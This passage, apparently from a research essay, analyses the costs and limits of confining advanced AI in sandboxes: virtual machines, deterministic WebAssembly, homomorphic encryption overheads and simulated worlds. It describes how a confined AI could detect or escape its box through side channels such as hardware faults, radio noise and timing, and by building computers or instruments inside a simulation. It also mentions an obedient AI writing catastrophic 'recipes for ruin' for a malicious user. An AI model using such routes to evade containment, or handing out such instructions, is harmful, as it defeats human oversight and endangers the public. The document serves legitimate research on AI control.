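An agent that acts has no such guarantee, because its choices affect what it observes. For example, an agent might have two buttons, a left one that always gives half a point and a right one that gives a whole point. On one interpreter, the shortest program that fits the agent's experience could describe a world in which pressing the right button ends all reward forever. An agent that trusts this program always presses the left button, so it never gathers the evidence that the program is wrong. On another interpreter, an agent running the same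 code might press the right button on the first day. The two interpreters may differ by only a small constant in the sense of the theorem, but the agent that avoids the right button loses another half point at every step.

So Bennett has a good case against the claim that a piece of software would perform brilliantly wherever it ran, but a weaker one against putting an existing AI in a sandbox. Its developers have already tested it on one interpreter, and they can use the same interpreter inside the sandbox or emulate it exactly. A faithful emulator gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and only the running time changes.

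Speed does matter when the environment keeps changing while a system computes. If a robot's controller runs ten times too slowly, the robot will fail to catch a ball. In a virtual environment, the operators can avoid this by pausing the simulation until the controller has finished. They can't do this if they later copy the controller to a real robot.

### Whether physics is computable

Turing's theorem is about machines that follow rules, and it does not show that nature follows any rules a computer could use. The physical Church–Turing thesis is the further claim that a universal machine can compute whatever any physical system does. This is a claim about the world, so mathematicians cannot prove it from their axioms, and it could turn out to be false.

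The plain version of the thesis ignores how much computation a simulation takes. The efficient version adds that the number of steps grows only moderately with the size of the system, which computer scientists usually take to mean no faster than some fixed power of that size. Simulating 100 particles takes on the order of 10,000 steps if the work grows as the square of the number of particles, but about 10³⁰ if it doubles with each added particle. A useful sandbox needs the efficient version to hold, at least for the kinds of process that its operators care about.

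The physicist David Wolpert has worked out what follows from the plain version. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, divides a universe into a computer, whose memory can grow whenever necessary, and a finite environment around it. Time passes in discrete steps. A function g takes the starting state of the environment, w₀, and of the computer, n₀, and gives their states at any later time t:

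g(t, w₀, n₀) = (w_t, n_t)

In his version, the physical Church–Turing thesis holds for a universe if a Turing machine can compute g. He also defines a reverse thesis, which holds if the universe can run any Turing machine, given the right starting conditions. He proves that a universe that obeys the reverse thesis can simulate any universe that obeys the ordinary one. A "universe" here can be a simplified portion of a cosmos, so the result could apply to a computer simulating a flask of chemicals.

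The theorem depends on two conditions, and Wolpert does not assume that our universe meets either. He describes the argument over whether it obeys the ordinary thesis as endless. Theorists have devised contrived physical systems whose future no computer could calculate, and some researchers have responded by restricting the thesis to systems that people could build in a finite time. Wolpert adds that cosmology might mean that the reverse thesis does not hold. If the theses are only approximately true of our universe, some approximation of his results may still apply.

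Physics offers some support for the plain thesis. In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a picture in which a bounded region of space contains only a finite amount of information, perhaps 10⁶⁹ qubits (the quantum counterparts of bits) for each square metre of its surface. If the cosmological constant, which governs the accelerating expansion of space, is in fact constant, the observable universe contains about 10¹²² qubits. A finite universe would support the plain thesis, but it would not make simulation practical, because an ordinary computer needs up to 2ⁿ numbers to describe n qubits.

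Wolpert's definition of simulation also sets no time limit. The computer must eventually reach the correct future state and stop, which might take a second or far longer than the age of the Earth. He proves that a universe obeying both theses can simulate itself, including the computer that runs the simulation. An AI could therefore, in principle, simulate an Earth that contains its own data centre. The proof does not show that such a simulation would run fast enough to be useful.

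The theorem also doesn't provide the information that the simulation requires. To simulate a flask of chemicals, a computer needs a program that captures the relevant laws and an accurate description of what is in the flask. The theorem shows that a suitable program and starting state exist, but somebody still has to find them. A confined AI that has to predict how a new drug will behave in the liver gains very little from the liver being computable if nobody has measured the enzymes involved.

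### Minds and economies as software

Even if physics were entirely computable, people might want things from an advanced AI that computation can't provide. But a few futurists have argued that almost everything an intelligent civilisation does could become computation. In one of the boldest versions, *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1992) describes robots spreading through space and competing for matter. The competition rewards those that use matter most efficiently, and eventually the inhabited part of the universe becomes a computer network in which every bit of activity is a meaningful computation.

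His estimates show why he thought this would be attractive. He puts a human brain at less than 10¹⁵ bits and allows a thousand times as much for a body and its surroundings, so a city of a million people takes 10²⁴ bits. The solar system has about 10⁵⁶ atoms. If 100 atoms could store a bit, it could hold 10³⁰ such cities. The inhabitants would earn their living by trading discoveries and services for memory and computing time. Some would be agents or bankers, and others would be artists whose work sold at prices that varied with taste.

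Moravec did not expect human minds to do well in a computer network. A person who had moved into one would still need a simulated body, because people begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours in a sensory deprivation tank. Simulating that body would take a lot of computation, and he compares the newcomer to someone in a deep-diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. AIs would not need a simulated body. His example is a chess program, which works directly on a compact mathematical description of the position, without a simulated board or opponent. If he is right, many AIs in a sandbox could do without a virtual environment.

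Anders Sandberg's *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999) reports the view that everything intelligent beings do, including their economy, art and emotion, can count as information processing. Sandberg thinks it would often be better to exist as software, which takes fewer resources and is easier to modify. He examines the physical limits on computation, including how densely matter can store information, how fast it can switch, how long signals take to arrive and how the machine gets rid of its heat. These limits still allow "Jupiter brains", computers the size of a planet or larger. He estimates that a solid diamond one could have a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, somewhat larger than the Earth's, before its own gravity crushed it.

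Moravec and Sandberg both leave a place for physical action, and neither was proposing to confine anything. In Moravec's economy, some inhabitants do the equivalent of manual work by converting undeveloped parts of the universe into computers, which creates new wealth for everyone else. A confined AI could design a better processor, but people would have to build it. Sandberg mentions limits on how well a system can acquire information and interact with the physical world, calls them obviously important, and sets them aside. A sandbox tightens those limits, so his survey is good evidence that computing can expand a long way, but little evidence of how much a computer could achieve without access to its surroundings.

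The fourth premise is appealing partly because of how people define advanced AI. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, expects an artificial general intelligence to be able to learn the work of a composer, a magazine editor, a mathematician or a car mechanic, but does not require it to be a good lifeguard. Of the four jobs, only the mechanic's obviously involves manual work. People who start from such a definition will conclude that most of an AI's output is information. But goals such as cheap housing or better care for the elderly also require a great deal of physical work, though software could plan much of it.

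If most of the benefit of an advanced AI can leave the sandbox as text, then much of the danger can too. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", simple and inexpensive instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. An AI would need no robots to write one, and an entirely obedient AI might do so for a malicious user. Anyone who defends the sandbox by arguing that physical reach adds little to what an AI can do must therefore accept that removing that reach also removes less of the danger.

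### What games and mathematics show

Games and mathematics are the best evidence that computation alone can produce something valuable, because the written rules define the problem completely. Nielsen points to AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without records of human games. It became far better than any human has ever been. Running it in a sandbox would have slowed it slightly but not otherwise limited it.

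Mathematics is a more useful example because people want its results for other purposes. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The computer worked through well over a thousand cases, too many to check comfortably by hand, and some mathematicians hesitated to accept the result. Georges Gonthier removed most of the doubt in 2005, when he completed a version of the proof in a formal language and a program verified every step.

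A proof checker can be a fairly small program, so the operators can put the problem, the AI and the checker in the same sandbox and establish whether a proof is valid without any outside information. Few other kinds of work are as easy to check there. An engineer who designs a bridge, for example, eventually has to find out whether it stands. People still have to read the formal statement of the theorem, because the checker confirms only that the proof establishes that statement, not that the statement is the one they meant.

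Success in mathematics supports the argument only for problems that people can state as completely as mathematical ones. The rules of Go fit on a page, but nobody has described the human liver in enough detail to predict the effects of an unfamiliar drug. Nielsen points out that scientists generally need more than deduction from first principles, because they also depend on many contingent facts that somebody has to observe, sometimes over long periods. He still expects a superintelligence to remove many of the obstacles that slow research today, partly because robots could collect data much faster than people do, but a confined AI would have to give up that advantage.

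Some discoveries may be out of reach with or without a sandbox. The number of possible material objects grows exponentially with their size, and Nielsen thinks it likely that many powerful technologies will never be found, no matter how much intelligence or computing power goes into the search. That would limit an AI with a thousand laboratories too, so it should not count as a loss from confinement. The loss consists of facts that the AI could have gathered itself and that people have not yet recorded. There are probably a great many of these in medicine, though there may be almost none in number theory.

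## What it costs to run an AI inside a sandbox

The case for a sandbox depends on its computing overhead being tolerable. For the AI's own computation, the overhead can be almost nothing or a factor of thousands, depending on how the operators isolate it. A virtual machine adds little because it runs most of the AI's instructions unchanged. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without being able to read it, adds far more because it replaces every multiplication with many other arithmetic operations. If the AI also needs a simulated world, running that world adds separate overhead.

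### What theory guarantees

A universal machine can take longer to do a computation than the machine it imitates if their designs are very different. Theorists often study this slowdown using a Turing machine with several tapes, each with its own reading head. A machine with one tape can imitate it, but has to move back and forth between the places where the heads would be, so T steps of the original machine can take about T² steps. In 1966, Hennie and Stearns showed in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* that adding a second tape reduces this to about T log T.

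Their machine copies the original tapes onto parallel tracks of a storage tape and uses its other tape to move symbols around. It slides the contents of each track so that the next symbol to read is always in one "home" column. Sliding a whole track at every step would again take about T² steps. The machine therefore divides each track into storage areas of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more squares on either side of the home column, with spare room in each, so that most moves disturb only the smallest areas. The saving is easy to calculate:

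1. A rearrangement that reaches the *i*-th area takes at most β·2ⁱ operations, where β is a constant.
2. In T steps, such a rearrangement happens at most T/2ⁱ⁻² times, because it leaves enough room near the home column for many small moves.
3. All the rearrangements that reach exactly that far therefore take at most 4βT operations.
4. None reaches beyond area 2 + log₂ T, so the total for one track is at most 4βT(2 + log₂ T).

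At a billion steps a second, a computation of T = 10¹⁵ steps takes about 12 days. The logarithm of T is about 50, so the simulation takes about 19 months, whereas T² steps would take some 30 trillion years. These figures leave out a constant factor that grows with the number of tapes. The construction also produces a separate two-tape machine for each original. A single fixed machine can simulate any of them from a description, but this multiplies the time by another constant that depends on the description.

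In practice, a sandbox can slow an AI by far less than a factor of 50. The logarithm comes from moving symbols along a tape, whereas an ordinary processor can go straight to any address in its memory. The operators can also run the sandbox on the same type of processor the AI would use outside, so most of the AI's instructions need no translation.

### Running most instructions directly

In 1974, Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg set out three requirements for a virtual machine. A program must behave inside it as it would on the physical machine, apart from timing and the amount of memory available. The hypervisor, which runs the virtual machine, must keep control of the real memory and devices. The processor must execute nearly all of the program's instructions without intervention from the hypervisor.

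They also gave a condition under which engineers can build such a system. An instruction is sensitive if it changes how the machine allocates memory and devices, or behaves differently depending on that allocation. An instruction is privileged if the processor stops and hands control to the hypervisor when an ordinary program tries to use it. If every sensitive instruction is also privileged, the hypervisor can run the whole guest system as an ordinary program and step in only when the processor stops. Adding two numbers is not sensitive, so it runs at full speed.

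The x86 processors in most personal computers long failed this condition. One of their instructions could switch off interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor to respond. If an ordinary program tried this, the processor ignored that part of the instruction and carried on, so a hypervisor could not detect its guest's attempt. Early virtualisation software had to find and rewrite such instructions as the guest ran. Manufacturers later added hardware support that made this unnecessary.

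The overhead of a virtual machine depends mainly on how often the hypervisor has to intervene. If it intervenes once every 100,000 instructions, and each interruption takes as long as 2,000 ordinary instructions, the program takes 2 per cent longer to run. A neural network spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, which seldom requires the hypervisor. A program that constantly reads files or exchanges messages usually slows down more.

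WebAssembly is a portable instruction format for running untrusted code in browsers and on servers. The host translates each program into instructions for its own processor, and the translated code can reach only the memory and functions that the host has given it. Programs can run more slowly because the host has to enforce the memory limits, and because the translator may produce less efficient code than a compiler that targets the processor directly. The slowdown varies with the program and the translator.

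Cloud companies also offer confidential computing, in which hardware shields a program's data from the owner of the machine. On a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models, the data arrives encrypted. The chip decrypts it before doing any arithmetic, so the main overhead comes from moving data rather than calculating. This protects an AI from snooping by the machine's owner, but it does not stop the AI from misusing its interfaces.

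### The claim that boxing is free

A forum post, *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, claims that a sandbox can keep outside information from an AI "with no performance penalty". The sandbox would be an improved form of WebAssembly with no clock, network or source of randomness. A program inside it would always do the same thing given the same inputs, so it could not, for example, learn about its surroundings by timing its own operations.

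Random hardware faults, such as those from cosmic rays, would remain. According to the post, these are useless to the AI because nobody can learn anything from pure noise. But many hardware faults are not pure noise, since they can depend on the chip's temperature or, in an attack such as RowHammer, on what the program does to neighbouring memory. Armstrong's design for an AI in a virtual machine treats unexpected bit flips as evidence of the outside world for much the same reason.

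The post also assumes that the operators choose the training data very carefully. It uses a test from the writer davidad, under which the data should be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds built the AI and atoms followed different laws. Games of Go a program plays against itself pass this test, but human writing fails it badly. The argument therefore does not cover a language model trained on the internet. Leaving out human writing might not slow the computer, but the AI would be unable to do much of what people want from a language model.

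The post gives no speed measurements. Davidad expects determinism to take extra work on GPUs, but without a noticeable loss compared with good existing practice. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the result. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. To get identical results every time, developers have to fix the order in which thousands of small calculations are combined, even when another order would be faster.

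The claim is plausible for the running time of a deterministic software sandbox, at least if its engineers are skilled. But it covers only what leaks into the sandbox. Information can still leak out, because the AI's computation makes the processor emit radio noise and a person has to read the AI's answers.

### Christiano's encrypted box

In 2010 Paul Christiano proposed running the AI under encryption, so that nobody could extract anything from what leaked out. For example, someone who wants a stranger to add 12 and 30 without seeing them can add 5,000 to the first and 7,000 to the second. The stranger adds 5,012 and 7,030, and the owner subtracts 12,000 from the result to get 42. This does not work for multiplication. A fully homomorphic scheme handles both operations, which are enough to build any computation. Craig Gentry described the first such scheme in 2009.

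Christiano's box uses such a scheme as follows:

1. The operators encrypt the AI's program and data, and keep the secret key well away from the machine that will run them.
2. The host runs the encrypted program, and every intermediate result is also encrypted.
3. The AI writes an encrypted answer.
4. A checking program, which also works on encrypted data, tests the answer and produces one encrypted bit, for pass or fail.
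5. The operators decrypt that bit. They decrypt the answer only if it has passed, and otherwise delete everything.

In the most ambitious version, the answer is a new AI that has passed an automatic test of its goodwill towards people. The new AI then runs under encryption, and the operators decrypt only its output. Christiano accepted that the goodwill test would be very hard to write. The box works much better for problems such as factoring, where the checking program only has to multiply the factors.

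His security argument works by contradiction. If a dangerous AI could detectably affect the outside world while running under encryption, an observer could use that effect to tell it apart from an encrypted harmless program. But a secure encryption scheme makes it infeasible to tell two encrypted programs apart. The observer would still learn roughly how long the program is and how long it ran. The argument fails if the secret key leaks, which may happen through radio noise from a computer that uses the key.

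Encryption slows the computation because the host cannot read the data it processes. Normally, a program tests a condition and runs only the branch that applies. Under encryption, the host cannot read the result of the test, so it has to run both branches and combine their results. It also cannot detect when the AI has finished, so it cannot stop early.

CKKS, the encryption scheme researchers generally use for neural networks, adds further computational overhead. It represents data as polynomials whose coefficients can be thousands of bits long. It can only add, multiply and shift numbers around, so programmers must approximate every other function with a polynomial. Each encrypted value also allows only a limited number of successive multiplications before the host must refresh it with a computationally intensive operation called bootstrapping.

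### Measured costs of encrypted models

Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Cerium*, timed three neural networks with and without encryption. ResNet-20 is a small network that classifies images, and BERT-Base is an older language model that analyses text but does not write it. Llama3-8B is a model with eight billion adjustable numbers, or weights, and is small by current standards. The two language models each received 128 tokens, the words or word fragments that such models process. These are the times on a single Nvidia B200 GPU:

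| Model | With encryption | Without encryption | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.456 seconds | 0.002 seconds | about 230 |
| BERT-Base | 28.3 seconds | 0.005 seconds | about 5,700 |
| Llama3-8B | 241 seconds | 0.02 seconds | about 12,000 |

Encrypted Llama has to bootstrap 5,890 times to read its 128 tokens. One bootstrap takes 14.5 milliseconds on this GPU, so bootstrapping would account for roughly 85 of the 241 seconds. Memory is also a problem, because the weights grow to 112 terabytes when the software converts them into the form that the encrypted arithmetic needs. Jayashankar and colleagues found a way to compress them to just under one terabyte, still about 60 times their size in an ordinary 16-bit format.

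Faster methods have already reduced these times. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the same Llama model on 128 encrypted tokens in 94.5 seconds on one H100, an older GPU than the B200. They did not time it without encryption, but *Cerium* gives an unencrypted time of about 0.03 seconds on an H100, which implies that encryption makes the model roughly 3,000 times slower. This comparison is approximate because the two teams used different encrypted versions of the model and the 0.03 is rounded.

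Eight H100s took 25.3 seconds, which was less than four times as fast as one H100 and used more than twice as much total GPU time. Operators can therefore get answers faster by adding GPUs, but each answer costs more.

These times cover only reading the prompt, up to the first token of the reply. For the rest of the reply, *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) estimates 1.61 minutes per token for the same model on one A100, an even older GPU. The estimate is the sum of separate timings for the parts of the model. At that rate, a reply of 500 tokens, about a page of text, would take more than 13 hours.

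None of these systems fully implements Christiano's box. Their designers wanted to protect a customer's prompt from the company that runs the model, so they left the company's weights unencrypted. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly excludes the weights from what it protects. Its system took 366.4 seconds to put 128 encrypted tokens through all 32 layers of the model on an H100, and most of the large multiplications combined encrypted data with unencrypted weights. Christiano's box would encrypt both, so each of those multiplications would take more computation. The compression method in *Cerium* also relies on unencrypted weights. Christiano's box would therefore probably need more computation than these measurements suggest, unless someone finds better methods for it.

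Training an AI inside the box would require encrypting a far longer computation than running one. *FHE Can't Save Us*, a later reply to Christiano, puts the overhead of encrypted computing at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times. It says a factor of 10 to 100 might be possible with several breakthroughs in algorithms and chip manufacturing, but that AI companies probably wouldn't accept even that much. Measured overheads for language models fall near the lower end of the 1,000 to 1,000,000 range.

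Some of the post's supporting figures are too pessimistic for neural networks. It reports that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit integers takes about nine seconds instead of nanoseconds, a slowdown by a factor of billions. But CKKS packs many numbers into each encrypted value (32,768 in Yu and colleagues' work) and processes them together. The post also gives a formula in which the computational overhead doubles with every additional operation in sequence. If that held for current methods, nobody could have run a 32-layer language model under encryption. Bootstrapping avoids this growth by letting the host refresh the encrypted values for as long as the computation lasts.

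The post also considers splitting the computation among several organisations so that no single one controls the AI. In secure multi-party computation, each organisation holds only a share of the data, and they exchange messages at every stage. The post estimates that adding this to homomorphic encryption would multiply the overhead by another 100 or more. A commenter suggested using multi-party computation alone and expected it to be far faster than homomorphic encryption. The nearest comparison in *Cerium* is with BOLT, which combines the two methods. BOLT took 91 seconds to run BERT-Base over a fast local network, against 8.8 seconds for pure homomorphic encryption on eight GPUs. A system without homomorphic encryption might do better, but the organisations would have to trust one another not to pool their shares.

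### From overhead to delay

A job that takes one hour outside the sandbox takes 63 minutes with an overhead factor of 1.05, an hour and a half with a factor of 1.5, and 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, with a factor of 10,000. The two small factors are illustrative values for light isolation that works well or badly, while 10,000 is close to the measured slowdown from encrypting Llama in *Cerium*.

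Overhead can also be expressed as a delay, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing. Suppose that the computing needed for a given task falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, a sandbox with overhead *F* needs F/gᵗ times as much computing as the unconfined AI needed at the start. The two are equal when gᵗ = F, so the delay is

t = log F / log g

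The table gives the delays if efficiency improves by a factor of three or six each year.

| Overhead factor | One-hour job | Delay at six times a year | Delay at three times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 63 minutes | 10 days | 16 days |
| 1.5 | 90 minutes | 3 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 2 hours | 5 months | 8 months |
| 3,000 | 125 days | 4.5 years | 7.3 years |
| 10,000 | 14 months | 5.1 years | 8.4 years |

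The rates of three and six are assumptions. Researchers can estimate the true rate only by comparing how much computing different models needed to reach the same level of performance, and the result depends on the models and tests they choose. If efficiency doubled each year, an overhead factor of 10,000 would mean a delay of more than 13 years. If it rose tenfold, the delay would be four years. An error in the overhead matters less because the delay grows with the logarithm of the overhead. If the factor were 5,000 instead of 10,000, the delay would be between 5 and 8 months shorter at the rates in the table.

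The calculation also assumes that every improvement works equally well inside the sandbox, which is reasonable for a virtual machine but doubtful for encryption. Some language models save computation by running only the parts of the network that suit each token. Encryption would hide that selection from the host computer, which would then have to run every part.

But the overhead of encryption is falling. THOR, a system from 2025, took about 600 seconds to run encrypted BERT-Base on a single A100. Jayashankar and colleagues reduced this to 66 seconds, and You and colleagues to 24.6. Much of that gain came from using the GPU more efficiently, so we can't infer from it how far the overhead can fall.

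A delay of a few weeks would probably not discourage a developer who took the risks seriously. But a company that ran its AI under encryption would remain years behind competitors who did not, as long as encryption slowed computation by a factor of thousands. Encryption is easier to justify for a short job whose answer a program can check. With a slowdown of 10,000 times, a computation that normally takes one minute would take about a week.

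## What it costs to simulate a world around the AI

An AI that proves theorems needs little more than a computer, but one that learns to drive or run a factory also needs simulated surroundings. Simulating them takes resources beyond those used to isolate the AI, because a world model has to compute what the AI observes after every action. The amount of computation depends mainly on how much of the world the model has to reproduce. Even a world model for a simple robot vacuum cleaner could require a great deal of computation if it simulated every grain of dust.

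In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) ask how far operators can simplify a world model without any agent being able to notice. They ask this about testing, but the same question applies to permanent confinement in a virtual environment.

### What an agent can notice

An agent acts and observes outcomes, and it has no other contact with its surroundings. Rosas and colleagues call the complete relationship between actions and outcomes the interface. For every sequence of actions *a*, it gives the probability of every sequence of outcomes *y*:

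p(y₀, …, y_t | a₀, …, a_t)

Later actions cannot affect earlier outcomes. The interface does not specify what produces the outcomes, but in a simulation they come from a program with a hidden state *s*. At each step, the program takes the agent's action *a* and draws an outcome *y* and a new state *s′* with probability κ(y, s′ | a, s). Rosas and colleagues call such a program a transducer.

No agent, however intelligent, can distinguish two world models with the same interface, because any experiment has the same probability of each result in both. This guarantee covers only what passes through the interface, not side channels such as the timing of the host's processor.

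Every interface has at least one transducer, the one whose state is the whole history of actions and outcomes. With two possible actions and two possible outcomes, there are 4³⁰ histories after 30 steps, or about 10¹⁸, which is too many to tabulate the probabilities for each. A good world model keeps only the parts of the history needed to predict future outcomes.

Rosas and colleagues give the example of a robot that can shuffle a deck of cards or move the top card to the bottom, but sees only the colour of the top card. A 52-card deck has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders. Since the robot can't see suits or numbers, the simulator needs to track only the pattern of red and black, which has about 5 × 10¹⁴ possible states. The storage needed falls less sharply, from 226 bits for an order to 49 bits for a colour pattern. The number of states matters more to operators who want to analyse every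 situation the robot could be in.

### Reducing a small world by hand

Suppose an agent has a torch that runs on one battery, which is either red or blue. The agent can't see the colour. It can press the switch or replace the battery. A charged battery always produces a flash, after which it has an even chance of being flat. The dispenser gives a blue battery in return for a red one, but in return for a blue one it gives a red battery 30 per cent of the time. The world has four hidden states:

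| Hidden state | If the agent presses the switch | If the agent replaces the battery |
|---|---|---|
| Charged red | Light, then charged red (½) or flat red (½) | Dark, then charged blue |
| Charged blue | Light, then charged blue (½) or flat blue (½) | Dark, then charged red (0.3) or charged blue (0.7) |
| Flat red | Dark, then flat red | Dark, then charged blue |
| Flat blue | Dark, then flat blue | Dark, then charged red (0.3) or charged blue (0.7) |

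A designer can merge states into groups if any two states in the same group meet two conditions. For every action, both states must give each outcome with the same probability. After each action and outcome, both must also have the same total probability of leading into each group.

The two charged states meet both conditions. Each gives light when the agent presses the switch, then has an even chance of staying charged. After a replacement, each always leads to a charged battery, since 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. The colours of the new batteries differ, but both colours are in the same group. The two flat states also match, so the four states become two, charged and flat. The designer can't merge charged with flat, because pressing the switch gives light in one and darkness in the other.

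Computer scientists call this kind of merging bisimulation. Rosas and colleagues prove that it leaves the interface unchanged, but a small change to the simulated world can rule it out. If a flash drained a red battery only a quarter of the time, a charged red battery would have a 9/16 chance of three flashes in a row, compared with 1/4 for a blue one. An agent could learn to tell the two colors apart by counting flashes, so the designer would have to keep all four states.

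### Small models and readable ones

Merging doesn't always remove every redundancy. Suppose two drawers each hold a coin, and an agent can set each coin to heads or tails. Later it can open either drawer and see the coin inside, but opening one then turns both coins to tails. This world has four hidden states, HH, HT, TH and TT. No two behave alike, so the designer can't merge any of them.

Yet every probability for TT equals the one for HT plus the one for TH minus the one for HH. The chance of finding heads is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 in the left drawer and 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 in the right. A model can therefore replace TT with weights of 1 on HT, 1 on TH and −1 on HH, and still give the correct probability for everything the agent might see. An ordinary model needs a separate state for each of the four situations in which both answers are certain, so it cannot do this with three states.

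Rosas and colleagues show that world models with a finite number of states can always be reduced to the smallest possible size if designers allow negative weights. But negative weights can't be probabilities, so operators can no longer sample a sequence of hidden states and read it as an account of what happened. The smaller model saves memory but makes the simulation harder to understand.

Operators who want to know what an AI could learn from its world need another kind of model, which groups histories that lead to identical predictions for every future plan of action. A torch that starts with a charged battery has three such groups. The battery is certainly charged at the start or just after a replacement, has an even chance of being charged after a flash, and is certainly flat after a press that gave no light. The model needs three states instead of two, but the agent can always work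 out which one applies. Rosas and colleagues call this model an ε-transducer. They prove that it is the smallest model whose state depends only on the past that an agent could have observed, and that every other model of that kind reduces to it.

Investigating an accident calls for a model that can run backwards from a bad outcome to its causes, but many models can't. For example, after an agent replaces a torch's battery, the odds that the old battery was flat depend on how often the agent had pressed the switch, which the torch's current state doesn't record. Operators can still estimate earlier states from the full log of actions and outcomes.

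No single model is best for saving memory, learning what the AI could know and tracing accidents, so operators who want to do all three may need several. The results also assume that the simplified world reproduces the original interface exactly. Nobody has an exact interface for a kitchen, let alone an economy, so designers have to use approximations.

### How an agent can defeat the savings

A simulator can save computation by generating only what the agent observes. A video game doesn't draw the rooms behind the player, and a world model needn't generate the contents of a drawer until somebody opens it. It must then store what it has generated. For the card-handling robot, Rosas and colleagues propose a model that counts only the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle. Those counts give the right odds for the next colour during the first pass through the deck. From the 53rd card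 on, however, the same colours should return in the same order, and a simulator that kept only the counts would get many of them wrong. The simulator must store more if the agent takes notes and checks them against what it sees later.

Another way is coarse graining, which replaces many small details with a few averages. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but a simulator needs only the temperature to produce a thermometer reading. This works until the agent builds a microscope and watches a pollen grain jitter as molecules strike it. The simulator could add random jitter, but a second microscope pointed at the same grain would have to show the same movements. In general, a new instrument adds outcomes to the interface, so a designer may have to separate states that were previously safe to merge. For example, if a lens showed the battery's colour, the simulator would have to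 track all four states of the torch again. If an instrument reveals quantum effects, the computation needed can grow exponentially with the number of particles.

Designers can instead limit what simulated instruments can detect. A microscope that never resolves anything smaller than a grain of sand takes little compute to simulate. That limit may not affect a test of a delivery robot, but an AI meant to study cells would be useless there.

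Computers that the agent builds inside its world are a harder problem. The simulator can't invent plausible results, because the agent can easily check many of them, such as the prime factors of a large number. The simulator therefore has to do the computation, or another one that gives the same answer. If it imitates each electronic component of the agent's computer, it may need thousands of operations for every one that computer performs.

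Designers can avoid most of this extra work by passing the agent's programs directly to the host, much as a virtual machine does, but only for computers they recognise. Minecraft players have built working computers from the game's simulated wiring, and a capable AI could presumably do the same with water valves or falling dominoes. The operators can also slow the world down while the simulator catches up. An agent whose only clock is inside the world won't notice, but the operators will wait longer for results. A fixed limit on computing in the world keeps the simulator's workload manageable, but a test under that limit reveals little about an AI that could acquire more computers after its release.

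### What generated worlds can sustain

Developers can build a learned world model without writing out the world's rules. They train a neural network on recordings, mostly video, until it can predict what a camera would show next after a given action. The network needs about as much computation to draw a waterfall as a blank wall, but its predictions of how either behaves are only approximate.

*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that turns a written description into a world that a user can explore immediately. The system produces high-definition video (720p) at 24 frames a second. The world remains largely consistent for several minutes, and the system can recall what it displayed up to about a minute earlier. Errors tend to accumulate because each frame depends on the ones before it. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also report a narrow range of actions,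 difficulty in modelling several independent agents and inaccurate geography. Text in the world is often legible only if the user supplied it in the description. This would be a serious handicap for an AI that had to read an instrument or a book.

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, in October 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double the previous limit. That comparison is hard to reconcile with the several minutes claimed for Genie 3, though the figures may measure different things. According to Google's *Genie 4 is now available*, the company still offers Genie 3 to users who want longer runs and has raised that model's limit from 60 seconds to three minutes per generated world. TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping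 stone'* reports that details in Genie 4 drift and that objects abruptly change or vanish.

Other developers have reached similar picture quality. *WorldPlay* (2025) also generates 24 frames a second at 720p, and returns relevant old frames to the network's working memory when the user revisits a place. *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026) reaches 40 frames a second at that resolution with a network of five billion weights, but notes that open systems rarely combine high resolution, long memory and real-time speed. According to *DreamForge-World 0.1 Preview* (2026), this is because a network runs faster if it uses only the last few frames, but must retrieve much older ones to stay consistent over long periods.

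The longest run comes from *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026), which presents an uninterrupted hour of generated video, with coherent scenes and steady picture quality, as a qualitative stress test. A world can look fine for an hour and still lose a tool that somebody put down in the first minute. Permanent confinement would also last far longer than an hour. A year at 24 frames a second is about 757 million frames, roughly half a million times as many as in a minute.

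A more promising design, used in *Programmable World Model* (2026), keeps an explicit record of the state of the world and uses the video network mainly to draw it. This makes the world substantially more consistent. For example, a tool left on a bench stays there because the record includes its position. But the rules for updating the record must cover everything the AI might do with the tool, which brings back much of the work of writing a conventional simulator.

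### Simulated success and real success

Trials on real robots are slow and expensive, so roboticists have measured how well generated worlds predict reality. They run several policies (the programs that choose a robot's actions) in a world model and in a real room, then compare how often each succeeds. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* that their model preserved the policies' ranking and reproduced robot arm movements well, but realistic contact with objects remained difficult to simulate.

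Some later results show nearly perfect correlations. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight policies, which each chose their next action based on the latest generated picture. The results had a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The whole test took the equivalent of 100 hours on one H100 GPU. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, but its test replayed recorded actions, so the policies never had to react to mistakes in the generated pictures.

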